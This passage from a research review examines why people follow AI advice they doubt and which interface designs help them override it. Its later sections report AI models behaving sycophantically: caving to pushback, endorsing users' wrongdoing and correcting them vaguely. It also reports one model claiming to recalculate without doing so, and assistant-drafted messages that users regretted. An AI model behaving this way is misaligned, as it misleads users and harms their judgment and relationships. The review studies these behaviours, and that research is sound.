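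People nevertheless took these hedges seriously, and their acceptance of correct moves that came with one fell from 87% to 49%. Compared with a description alone, hedging based on the AI's uncertainty would lead people to accept about four fewer wrong moves per 100 and about seven fewer correct ones. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good.

Hedges that language models produce unprompted may be more informative, but they are often missing. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found hedges in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. A hedge was about 2.2 times as likely when the answer was wrong, just short of the factor of 2.4 needed to justify overriding the AI in the earlier example. If hedges were equally informative when the person and the AI disagree, a hedge would raise the person's chance of being right from 29% to about 48%. But three quarters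 of the wrong answers contained no hedge, so someone who relied on hedges would get no warning about them.

### Scores and highlighted words

Confidence expressed as a number can be less reliable than confidence expressed in words, even though it looks more precise. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a language model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words and in 80% when it gave a numerical score.

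People's confidence in their decisions can rise with the AI's confidence, even when the AI is wrong. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was highly certain and 5.6 when it was not. Whether the AI was right made a smaller difference (5.8 against 5.7). Longer answers can have a similar effect. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations raised people's confidence in an AI's answers but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

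A low confidence score can also make people doubt an answer without changing what they do. Villavicencio and colleagues asked 192 people eight difficult medical questions and gave them answers from a language model, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each reasoning step, some saw uncertain words highlighted in red, and the rest saw no information about uncertainty.

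A score for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers but did not change how often they agreed with the AI. This is consistent with the score raising doubts that people did not act on. They may have had no better answer, since few people can answer hard medical questions unaided. Scores for individual steps made participants search the web and open links less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that these scores encouraged people to rely on the AI and its uncertainty cues instead of checking facts themselves.

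Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often. Marking a few words as doubtful may have made the rest of the answer look trustworthy. None of the three displays reliably improved accuracy. They also differed in how the researchers calculated and presented uncertainty, so the level of detail alone may not have caused the differences in results.

### Confident accusations

In a study of lie detection, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) found that people strayed furthest from an AI's ratings when it was most certain. They asked 373 people to judge whether ten written accounts of events such as car accidents were true. An AI rated each account on a scale from -50 (certainly a lie) to 50 (certainly true), and participants then gave their own rating on the same scale. The researchers told some participants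 that the AI was 89% accurate and others that it was 54% accurate, and both figures were about right.

When the AI judged an account to be a lie, participants rated it an average of 19.4 points closer to the truthful end than the AI did. When the AI judged an account to be true, their ratings differed from the AI's by only 5.3 points, in the other direction. The more confidently the AI called an account a lie, the further participants' ratings were from the AI's. With the 89% accurate AI, this gap grew only at the higher levels of confidence.

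Loconte and colleagues offer two explanations. People may overestimate their ability to detect lies, and those who thought they were better than the AI did depart further from it. People also tend to assume that others are honest and may be reluctant to accuse someone falsely. In the override threshold, a false accusation raises $C_c$, the harm of following the AI when it is wrong, so weaker doubt is enough to justify an override.

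But a larger departure may not mean that people gave less weight to the AI. Suppose someone would rate an account at 10 on their own and always moves halfway to the AI's rating. If the AI's rating is -5, the person settles on 2.5, which is 7.5 points away from the AI. If the AI's rating is -45, the person settles on -17.5, which is 27.5 points away, even though they now agree that the account is a lie. People who give the AI a fixed weight and tend to believe what they read could therefore produce much of the reported pattern.

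Participants did reject some good advice. Loconte and colleagues measured how well ratings separated true accounts from lies, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The more accurate AI scored 0.90 on its own, but people who used it scored 0.76. Moving every rating halfway to the same fixed point would not lower this score, so participants must also have changed the order of the ratings, often for the worse. People who used the less accurate AI scored 0.57, not significantly better than the AI's 0.54.

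The researchers assigned the AI's confidence levels at random, so a very confident accusation was no more likely to be right than a hesitant one. Ignoring confidence would therefore have been sensible, though participants had no way of knowing this. They also gave no rating before seeing the AI's, so it is unclear whether a confident accusation made them suspicious or whether they already believed the writer. Asking for their rating first would help separate these explanations.

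## Interface designs that help people act on their doubts

Besides changing the wording of an AI's answer, designers can delay the answer, show evidence next to it, or make it easier to reject. A delay may help people notice a possible error, and evidence may help them judge whether it is one. Someone who already believes the answer is wrong may need only a simple and safe way to reject it.

### Cognitive forcing

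A cognitive forcing function is a feature that interrupts a quick decision and makes people think before they continue. Doctors used such features, such as checklists and pauses during diagnosis, before AI researchers did. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them with AI advice.

Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and then chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI recommended replacements and explained them, but for a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and recommended replacing something else. Some participants saw this advice immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs:

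- **On demand:** participants saw the advice only if they clicked a button.
- **Answer first:** participants made both choices alone, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- **Wait:** participants saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the advice appeared after 30 seconds.

The table shows which ingredient people chose to remove when the AI was wrong.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
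|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made a different mistake | – | 27% | 26% |

The forcing designs helped, but people who used them still did much worse on these meals than people who had no AI. When Buçinca and colleagues also counted which replacement people chose, the share who followed the AI fell only from 30% to 26%, a drop that was not statistically significant. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another.

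Forcing also made people less accurate when the AI was right. Across all meals, people chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy on the other three quarters from about 72% to 67%. This five-point loss nearly canceled the 19-point gain on the AI's errors because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong.

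Buçinca and colleagues did not ask participants whether they doubted particular answers, so the experiment cannot show which step improved. A 30-second wait gives people time to form their own view, which would mainly help them notice a disagreement, but it does not make disagreeing more comfortable.

The experiment provides only indirect evidence for the finding it is known for, that users dislike the designs that help them most. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5), but they were only slightly less keen to use the system frequently (3.62 against 3.78), a difference that was not significant. The reported trade-off comes from a correlation in which people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to like and trust the system less. They may have disliked it because they had noticed its mistakes, not because it made them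 think.

Forcing may also help some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, the share of participants who got the whole decision right rose from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy effortful thinking and from 3% to 6% among the rest, and the second increase was not statistically significant. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient to remove.

Forcing designs do not work in every task. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients might become violent. Three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations.

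### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Researchers often recommend the answer-first design because of anchoring, people's tendency to start from the first answer they see and adjust it too little. People who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's answer start from their own, and will easily notice if the AI disagrees. Recording that first answer may also protect them from blame, since the mock jurors were more lenient towards radiologists who read the scan first.

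Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, found the opposite of what this argument predicts. They asked 300 people to imagine working in a university's student support office and to judge whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. Participants saw each student's grades, family background and tuition payments. Half saw the AI's prediction alongside this information, while the other half answered first, then saw the prediction and could revise their answer. The AI was wrong about four students.

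People who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had about 1.6 times the odds of following it when it was wrong, compared with people who saw it at once. For example, if 50% of the people who saw it at once followed a wrong prediction, about 61% of those who answered first would. The effect was statistically significant and did not depend on whether the AI explained its predictions. However, everyone judged the same four wrong predictions, so the size of the effect may depend on something unusual about the students those predictions were about.

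Spillner and colleagues found this surprising because participants who didn't care about the task could have kept their first answer and ignored the AI. They suggest that people who had already put time into a decision were more open to the AI's suggestion afterwards. Two other explanations are possible. People who first made the same mistake as the AI would have seen their answer confirmed and had no reason to recheck it. People with only a weak hunch may have dropped it when the AI disagreed, but might have stayed sceptical if they had seen the AI's answer first.

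The task may also matter. In the meal experiment, people could look at the photograph again and see the bread or rice that the AI had missed, but a table of grades contains no such visible error. Participants who answered first were right 67% of the time before seeing the AI's prediction, and the AI was right 73% of the time. Under the earlier disagreement formula, a participant who disagreed with the AI had about a 43% chance of being right. Participants changed their answer in only about 35% of disagreements, so overall they did not give in too easily, even though they followed more of the AI's errors.

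Some earlier studies favoured having people answer before they see the AI's advice. Spillner and colleagues cite one in which veterinary radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often, and another in which answering first improved the joint performance of people and AI. Neither result shows that people followed fewer wrong answers. Radiologists who agree less often may also reject more correct advice, and if an AI is more accurate than the people it advises, they can perform better just by following it more. Buçinca and colleagues did find that people followed wrong advice less often, but that result combines their three forcing designs.

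Answering first added little time in the student experiment. People who did so took an average of 16.4 minutes, compared with 13.8 minutes for the others, a difference of about ten seconds per student.

Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people answer before seeing the AI's advice. If answering first changes how often people follow wrong advice, rates from those experiments may not apply to products that show the AI's answer immediately. Spillner and colleagues suggest using the answer-first design mainly to learn how people's judgment complements an AI's, and showing the advice immediately in the finished system.

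### Evidence beside the answer

People who suspect that an AI's answer is wrong need a way to check it. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that put the evidence one click away. The 208 participants saw eight factual claims, such as one about whether a windmill ever generates as much energy as it took to build. Each claim came with an AI's verdict, the AI's certainty as a percentage, and two documents the AI had used. Two thirds of the participants also read an explanation of either the verdict or the AI's uncertainty.

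Participants chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. They used the prediction 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong, so they could partly tell the difference. The type of explanation did not significantly affect these choices.

People used the evidence far more than in earlier studies, where they had to follow links to outside pages. Warren and colleagues report that participants in those studies clicked the links 10% to 28% of the time. In the new experiment, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, probably because the documents were part of the same screen, which made checking easier. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, that fit this account. In those studies, explanations made people less likely to follow wrong advice only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving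 the task alone.

Participants who trusted the AI less said they used the evidence more often (a correlation of -0.29), while those who trusted it more relied more on its explanations (0.26). One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." This is encouraging because it suggests that some people respond to distrust by checking. But trust accounted for only about 8% of the differences in how often people used the evidence. Participants also rated their trust after the last claim, so some may have lost trust because the evidence contradicted the AI.

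The experiment cannot show how much the evidence helped, because every group had it. Participants had up to five minutes per claim and read instructions to treat all the documents as reasonably reliable. Outside an experiment, people would also have to decide whether to trust the source, and several participants complained that they could not see where the documents came from.

Adding an explanation can also lead people to check less of the evidence. Among participants without a written explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one. Warren and colleagues suggest that an explanation often gave people enough information to decide. Relying on the explanation saves time when it is accurate, but a person who reads nothing else would not discover if it misrepresents a document.

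### Showing who is likelier to be right

To apply the disagreement formula, a person needs to know their own accuracy and the AI's. *Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that estimates both for each case and compares them to guide the person.

The estimate of the AI's accuracy came from its confidence score. To estimate a person's accuracy, Ma and colleagues used four steps:

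1. The person judges 20 cases without help. The task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.
2. The system derives a set of simple rules that would produce those answers.
3. The person corrects any rules that do not match how they decide.
4. For each new case, the system applies the rules to similar past cases with known answers. If the rules are right on about eight in ten, it puts the person's chance of being right at about 80%.

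Ma and colleagues then tested three ways to use these estimates. The direct display showed people both estimates. In the adaptive workflow, people gave their own answer first when they were more likely to be right, and saw the AI's answer immediately when the AI was more likely to be right. The adaptive recommendation hid the AI's answer altogether when the person was more likely to be right.

| Condition | Accuracy of final decisions |
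|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| AI with its confidence score | 72.0% |
| Direct display | 75.8% |
| Adaptive workflow | 76.7% |
| Adaptive recommendation | 75.4% |

The AI alone was right 70% of the time. All three designs did better than showing only the AI's confidence, though the difference was clearly significant only for the adaptive workflow. When the AI was wrong, people agreed with it significantly less under both adaptive designs and somewhat less under the direct display. They did not agree significantly less when it was right, so the improvement was more selective than it seems to have been with forcing in the meal experiment.

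The direct display comes closest to helping people act on a doubt, because it can give them a reason to prefer their own answer. One participant said that getting the higher estimate "confirmed my opinion" when the AI disagreed. But of the 59 people who used the display, 14 doubted that the system could estimate their ability, and 15 said they ignored the display. Nineteen said they followed whichever estimate was higher. Five lost confidence when the system rated them poorly, which could lead someone to abandon a correct answer.

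Hiding the AI's answer prevents people from following it despite their doubts, but also removes any help it could have given. When people were more likely than the AI to be right but the AI was also right, they made more mistakes with the adaptive recommendation than with the other two designs. Users found the direct display and adaptive workflow more complex than a plain confidence score. All three designs need practice answers from each person and similar cases with known outcomes, which a newly hired doctor or a company facing an unusual decision may not have.

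The comparison also has to represent the AI's reliability accurately. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) found that people were more likely to follow a wrong recommendation when the AI was overconfident and less likely when its confidence matched its accuracy. A system that overestimates the AI's reliability could lead people to dismiss well-founded doubts.

### Questions and counter-evidence

A system could give people a specific reason to doubt an answer, instead of estimating whether the person or the AI is right. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) discuss two tools for doing this in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* They distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, people follow a machine without looking at available evidence against its answer. In the strong form, they know about that evidence and follow the machine anyway.

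Strong automation bias is close to following advice one doubts, though a person may know of contrary evidence and still sincerely believe the machine. Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of a 1992 flight simulation in which an electronic checklist advised pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots who used it, 75% shut down the engine, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional checklist. Other instruments contradicted the advice, but the result alone does not show how many pilots noticed.

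One proposed tool is a reflection machine, which shows users questions about a recommendation instead of offering another one. Questions for a doctor might include why the AI chose a diagnosis, whether a less likely one would fit, or what is unusual about the patient. Another proposed tool is a defeater, a signal built into the system that gives a reason to doubt the system's output. An undercutting defeater flags a problem with the data behind a recommendation, such as a blurred scan. A rebutting defeater presents evidence for a different conclusion, such as laboratory results that fit another disease better.

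Jovchevski and colleagues consider several objections. A reflection machine could have biases of its own, but they think this is less dangerous because it asks questions rather than supplying facts. People with only seconds to decide could not use one. Users might answer routine questions without thinking, so Jovchevski and colleagues recommend follow-up questions that users can't predict. They also say that too many defeaters could overwhelm people or teach them to ignore the signals, and they leave the right number to later research.

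Their paper contains no experiment, but other researchers have tested similar ideas. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan. A second had to consider what would happen if an important step changed. A third did both, and a fourth received no questions.

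People who examined assumptions accepted flawed work less often than those who considered a changed step, but not significantly less often than those who received no questions. They also gave the most accurate feedback in a simple comparison. But after adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, Ghosh and colleagues report that this group's odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half those of people without questions. These results conflict, so the experiment offers little support for asking about assumptions. In separate interviews, the questions led people to read parts of the plan they had skipped and return to the source material, which could at least help them notice errors.

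Earlier findings show when a defeater might work. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, seeing two similar cases that the AI had got wrong worked much like an undercutting defeater, but the unexplained conflicts between inputs in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* had no such effect. A defeater therefore needs to be easy to interpret. It also needs to appear mainly when the AI is wrong. If a system always presented the best argument against its recommendation, people would learn nothing from the argument's presence alone and would have to judge its strength every time.

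Neither tool addresses every reason people follow answers they doubt. Jovchevski and colleagues attribute strong automation bias mainly to excessive trust, which a good counterargument could reduce. But a radiologist who follows the AI because its finding will stay on file already doubts it, and more evidence would strengthen that doubt without removing the legal risk. Jovchevski and colleagues recognise this problem elsewhere, noting that requiring extensive justification for rejecting an AI's output makes people less willing to challenge it.

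### Second opinions

A second opinion can help someone who is reluctant to contradict an AI on their own. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) tested this in three experiments, in which 428, 516 and 336 online workers judged, with an AI's help, whether film reviews were positive or negative.

In the first experiment, some participants always saw another worker's judgment next to the AI's. They followed fewer wrong recommendations but rejected more correct ones, especially when the second opinion often disagreed with the AI. Their accuracy did not change significantly, although they took longer and felt more confident when they were right. The second experiment produced similar results whether the second opinion supposedly came from a person or another AI. This suggests that people responded to the opinion's content rather than to having a human ally.

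Lu and colleagues noticed that second opinions often contradicted the AI when it was right, so in the third experiment they let some participants choose when to see one. People with well-founded doubts could then get help with the answers they doubted, without seeing misleading objections to the rest.

The results across all participants were much the same as before, except that decisions did not take longer this time. People who requested at least one second opinion followed fewer wrong recommendations than similar participants who never saw any, without rejecting more correct ones, but only when the second opinions agreed with the AI relatively often. People chose whether to ask, so those who did may have differed from the comparison group in ways the researchers could not measure.

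A second opinion gives people new evidence as well as support, so these experiments do not show whether anyone became more willing to act on an existing doubt. Researchers could test this by asking people, both before and after they see the second opinion, how likely the AI is to be wrong. If their estimates stayed the same but they overrode the AI more often, the second opinion would have made it easier to act on their doubts.

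### Making it easier to reject an answer

None of these experiments varied how much work people had to do to reject the AI's answer. This design choice is the most relevant to doubted compliance because it can change what people do without changing what they believe. The insurer in the earlier example, which required a written reason for every rejection, could test this by letting staff reject a recommendation with one click and checking whether they rejected more of the wrong ones.

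Simplifying the procedure for disagreeing lowers the override threshold. Let $D$ again be the cost of disagreeing, now including paperwork and delay, and suppose that both kinds of error cost 1. If $D$ is 0.4, overriding is the better choice for the person only when their chance of being right is above $(1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7$. If a simpler procedure cuts $D$ to 0.1, the threshold falls to 0.55, so someone who puts their chance at 60% would now override. If their estimate is accurate, six in ten such overrides would correct an error and four would create one.

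Making AI advice easier to reject would help only if people's doubts were reasonably well founded. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, people already rejected most of the correct advice that contradicted them, so making rejection easier there could lead to worse decisions. Easier rejection would be more useful in a workplace where a random check found that employees had accepted many recommendations they privately believed were wrong.

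An "unsure" option would let people withhold agreement without having to prove the AI wrong. Warren and colleagues gave participants a similar option, to do more research, and they chose it for 64% of wrong predictions and 27% of correct ones. But the study had no comparison group that could only accept or reject the verdict, so the effect of the option itself is unknown. People also may not use such an option. Participants in the film quiz rarely declined to answer once they had access to the AI.

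Escalation, or passing a case to someone else, works best for doubts that are too weak to justify an override but too strong to ignore. Let $E$ be the total expected cost of escalating a case, including the reviewer's time and the reviewer's own mistakes. Leaving aside the discomfort of disagreeing, escalation is the best choice when

$E < \min\,[\,P C_c,\; (1-P) C_o\,]$

Here $P$ is the person's chance of being right, $C_c$ the loss from wrongly complying and $C_o$ the loss from wrongly overriding. If both losses are 1 and the loss from escalating is 0.2, escalating has the lowest expected loss when $P$ is between 0.2 and 0.8. If the loss from escalating is 0.4, because the reviewer is slow or often wrong, the range shrinks to 0.4–0.6. A reviewer who struggles with the same cases as the AI will also miss many of its errors, as the second people did in Berger and colleagues' analysis.

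An experiment could separate the effect of these designs from the effect of designs that help people notice errors. Everyone would see the same answers, rate how likely each was to be wrong, and then decide whether to follow it. The researchers would randomly vary only whether rejecting an answer took one click or a written explanation, and whether people could mark a case as unsure or pass it to someone else. They would then compare how often people in each group followed answers they had rated as probably wrong.

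### The right to override under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias.

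These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them with an amending regulation published on 24 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems, which include many used in recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

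Article 14 requires that people be able to override an AI, but it does not limit the effort an override takes or protect employees from blame if the AI turns out to be right. A system could offer a reject button that staff rarely press because each rejection needs a supervisor's approval. The EU now has a year, until the first deadline, to publish technical standards on how to comply. Those standards could have providers test both whether the button works and whether people use it when they believe the AI is wrong.

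## Model behaviours that support or weaken a user's doubts

A chatbot can respond in several ways when a user questions its answer. Suppose a tenant asks how much notice a lease requires. The chatbot answers 60 days, and the tenant replies, "I thought it was 30." The chatbot might insist on 60 and give a longer explanation. It might apologise and agree that the answer is 30. Or it might quote the clause and give the page number so the tenant can check it.

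Only the third reply points the tenant to evidence outside the chatbot. A chatbot that insists on its answer can persuade a tenant to drop a correct objection. If it gives in, its agreement feels like confirmation to the tenant, but a chatbot that agrees with every objection would also have agreed with a mistaken one.

### What a change of answer is worth

In the earlier example, a person who disagreed with a more accurate AI had a 29% chance of being right. The AI's reply to a challenge should change that figure only if it tends to reply differently when it is wrong. Let $w$ be the probability that it changes a wrong answer when challenged, and $r$ the probability that it changes a right one. The person's odds of being right then become

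$\text{odds} \times \dfrac{w}{r} \;\text{ if it gives in}, \qquad \text{odds} \times \dfrac{1-w}{1-r} \;\text{ if it insists}$

If an AI gives in 80% of the time whether its answer is right or wrong, the person's chance of being right stays at 29% whatever the AI replies.

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) measured how eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google respond to challenges. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. The researchers took conversations in which a model had already answered a question, added one line of pushback and asked for the answer again. They also asked again without the pushback, because models sometimes change an answer simply when asked twice. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so up to 26% of the time on longer arithmetic problems.

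The table shows how many percentage points each kind of pushback added to the share of changed answers on 240 moral questions.

| Model | User states the opposite view | User mildly disputes the answer without offering another |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

A tenant who writes "I think it's 30 days" may get a different response from one who writes "That doesn't look right", and which message is more likely to change the answer depends on the model. Claude Opus 5 barely changed its answers under either kind of pushback. The other models generally changed theirs most on questions they had answered inconsistently across attempts, so a model is most likely to agree with a user's objection when it had no settled answer.

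The moral questions had no answer key, so Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems to see whether models gave in for good reason. After a mild challenge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed wrong answers 65 percentage points more often than right ones, usually by redoing the calculation. It showed its working in 15% of replies without pushback and in 70% to 91% under most of the polite challenges, and about 85% to 94% of those replies reached the correct answer. When a user asserted the opposite answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones. In one conversation, it said it was recalculating but showed no working and gave a new wrong value.

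In a further test, the researchers put worked solutions into the conversation as if Sonnet 4.6 had written them, some sound and some with an error. Under one kind of challenge, the model corrected flawed solutions 57% of the time and abandoned sound ones 6% of the time. Under another, the rates were 38% and 4%. In both cases, it was about 9.5 times as likely to change its answer when the original was wrong. If the same rates applied to the person with a 29% chance of being right, a changed answer would raise that chance to about 80%. If the model insisted on its answer, the chance would fall to between 16% and 21%, so insistence should weaken a doubt without ending it. These rates come from one model and a small set of problems. Nine of the eleven models ran with reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum, and models that reason before replying may recheck their work more often.

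When a question has many possible answers, a model that gives in to a user's challenge may just replace one wrong answer with another. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) tested two very small open models, much weaker than the leading ones. Challenges turned right answers into wrong ones about 42% of the time, and wrong answers into right ones only 12.5% to 14% of the time.

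### When the model insists

Models that keep their answer when challenged tend to write longer replies with more elaborate justification, according to *Who Flips?* (2026). The extra length may make a wrong answer more convincing, as it did in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. The defence also comes from the same model that gave the first answer, so it may repeat the original mistake in more detail.

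In a self-diagnosis experiment reported in *What's the Difference?* (2026), people chose a diagnosis and then saw an AI recommend another. In 176 trials they kept their own diagnosis, and their confidence in it fell by 0.36 points on average. In 148 trials they switched, and were on average 0.24 points more confident in the AI's diagnosis than they had been in their own, so they showed no sign of lingering doubt on average. However, the people who switched may have had little confidence in their first diagnosis, and the AI was offering an opinion rather than answering an objection.

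Models should insist on their answer when the user is mistaken, but they often do so unclearly. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined replies to false statements in five languages and found that models tended to correct users indirectly and mix the correction with affirmation. The models were more indirect in Hindi and Yoruba than in English, German or Chinese. A study with 300 people suggested that such ambiguous replies may fail to correct users' misconceptions. If the lease actually required 60 days, a chatbot that began by praising the tenant's careful reading could leave the tenant believing it required only 30.

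### Doubts that users put in writing

Some users of chatbots do object openly. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 chatbot replies, each paired with the user's next message. They came from about 98,000 conversations that users had shared publicly or agreed to give to researchers, the latest from October 2025. In about three quarters of the pairs, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that someone could check. A language model sorted these responses into three types:

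- **Checking:** the user asked for evidence, an explanation or confirmation, as in "What is your source?"
- **Challenging:** the user disputed the answer or proposed a correction.
- **Accepting:** the user carried on without visibly doing either.

Users checked or challenged replies 28.7% of the time, mostly in particular conversations. Among conversations with at least five such exchanges, the tenth of users who questioned most checked or challenged at least 70% of replies. This group made up 14.0% of the conversations that began with a request for technical help and 12.4% of those that began with a search for information, but only 5.2% of those about writing. Technical errors may be easier to notice because users can run the code and see it fail.

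The wording of the reply had little to do with whether users questioned it. When a reply expressed uncertainty, users were only about 10% more likely to check it, relative to accepting it, and 4% more likely to challenge it. They were about twice as likely to challenge refusals, a much stronger association. Replies that suggested verification or included a link were also checked and challenged more often. These are correlations, so the links may not have prompted the questions. A user who already had doubts might have asked for sources and then questioned them.

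Chatbots seemed to appeal to research, reports or experts in 31.9% of replies, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The first figure is probably too high, because only 67% of the detected cases in a small audit were genuine. Exporting the conversations may also have removed some links. Even so, a user who doubted a claim about "research" usually had to ask the chatbot for the source or search for it.

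Biswas and Lin also found that users who had just challenged one reply challenged the next one 24.6 percentage points more often than users who had just accepted one. Most of this gap exists because some conversations contain many challenges. When the researchers shuffled the order of messages within each conversation, a gap of 18.3 points remained. The other six points or so could mean that the chatbot's response often failed to settle the objection.

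Researchers cannot tell from conversation records how many users had doubts. A user who suspects an error counts as accepting the answer whether they look it up elsewhere and move on or copy it anyway. A user who gives up and closes the window leaves no next message, so the analysis omits that exchange. Conversely, people may ask for a source out of curiosity rather than doubt. The 28.7% figure is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for how often people doubted a reply.

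### Declining to answer

A model can also withhold an answer that the user would have to question. In the personal finance experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, 242 participants used an AI that declined to advise on two of the first six questions, showing only the message "No advice available." They had read that it gave advice when its input was likely to help. Everyone received advice on the last two questions.

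Only participants who rated their own financial skill highly followed the AI's advice more often when it sometimes declined to give any. They switched to the recommended option 53.3% of the time, compared with 38.2% among similar participants whose AI always advised. Other participants switched slightly less often when the AI sometimes declined (68.1% against 73.4%), but that difference was not statistically significant.

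Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the increase in acceptance to reduced effort. The self-rated experts found the task less demanding when the AI sometimes declined to give advice (2.1 out of 5, compared with 2.6). But lower effort accounted for only about two percentage points of the increase, and participants rated the effort after making their decisions. The experts were not significantly more confident in the AI's recommendations, so there is little sign that they thought selective advice was better.

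The recommendations were always sound, so the experiment could not test whether people would accept more wrong answers too. Greater acceptance makes sense if an AI declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose it would get 15 of 100 questions wrong, but declines 20, including 10 of those 15. It then gets 75 of the remaining 80 right, and its accuracy rises from 85% to 94%. If the person in the earlier example, who is right 70% of the time, disagreed with one of those answers, they would have only a 13% chance of being right. If the AI declined at random, its accuracy would stay at 85% and disagreements would deserve as much attention as before. The experiment's AI did decline at random, and the self-rated experts still became more willing to follow it.

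### A warm tone

People might be less inclined to check what a friendly chatbot tells them. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested this with 199 people, who answered six factual questions, such as which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question and was wrong half the time. Some participants saw neutral answers, while others saw the same content rewritten with emojis and an opening such as "Amazing question!" Participants could consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

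Whether people checked the chatbot's answers was largely a matter of habit. Eighty-two people opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, while 63 never did. The chatbot's warmth made no significant difference to whether people checked. Many participants said they had checked when an answer sounded wrong, but they were not significantly more likely to check wrong answers than right ones. Their suspicions seem to have been a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

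The odds that participants agreed with a wrong answer were about twice as high when the chatbot was warm. Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth makes people more likely to side with the chatbot when their sources conflict. However, warmth raised the odds of agreeing with correct answers by nearly as much (a factor of 1.9), though that result narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth may therefore have made people more agreeable in general. Some participants may have found a page that contradicted the chatbot and chosen the chatbot's answer anyway, but the browser extension could not record what they believed when they chose.

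### Flattery and doubts about oneself

Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel may doubt their own conduct rather than the chatbot's answer. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that agreement can weaken that doubt too. Across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Models also endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

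Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with either a model that took their side or one that did not. Those who had the agreeable model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The experiments had no neutral condition, so criticism from the other model could explain part of the difference.

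Participants rated the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again. In one experiment, people thought less of advice when they believed it came from an AI rather than a person, but the advice influenced their judgment of the conflict just as much.

### Messages that users regretted

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They used AI models to classify the conversations and did not read users' messages themselves. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and 0.048% showed signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief.

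The researchers also looked for users who had acted against their own values on the AI's advice. They found signs of this in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that the AI had drafted or coached. Many later expressed regret, with phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". These phrases come from AI-written summaries, so they may not be the users' exact words.

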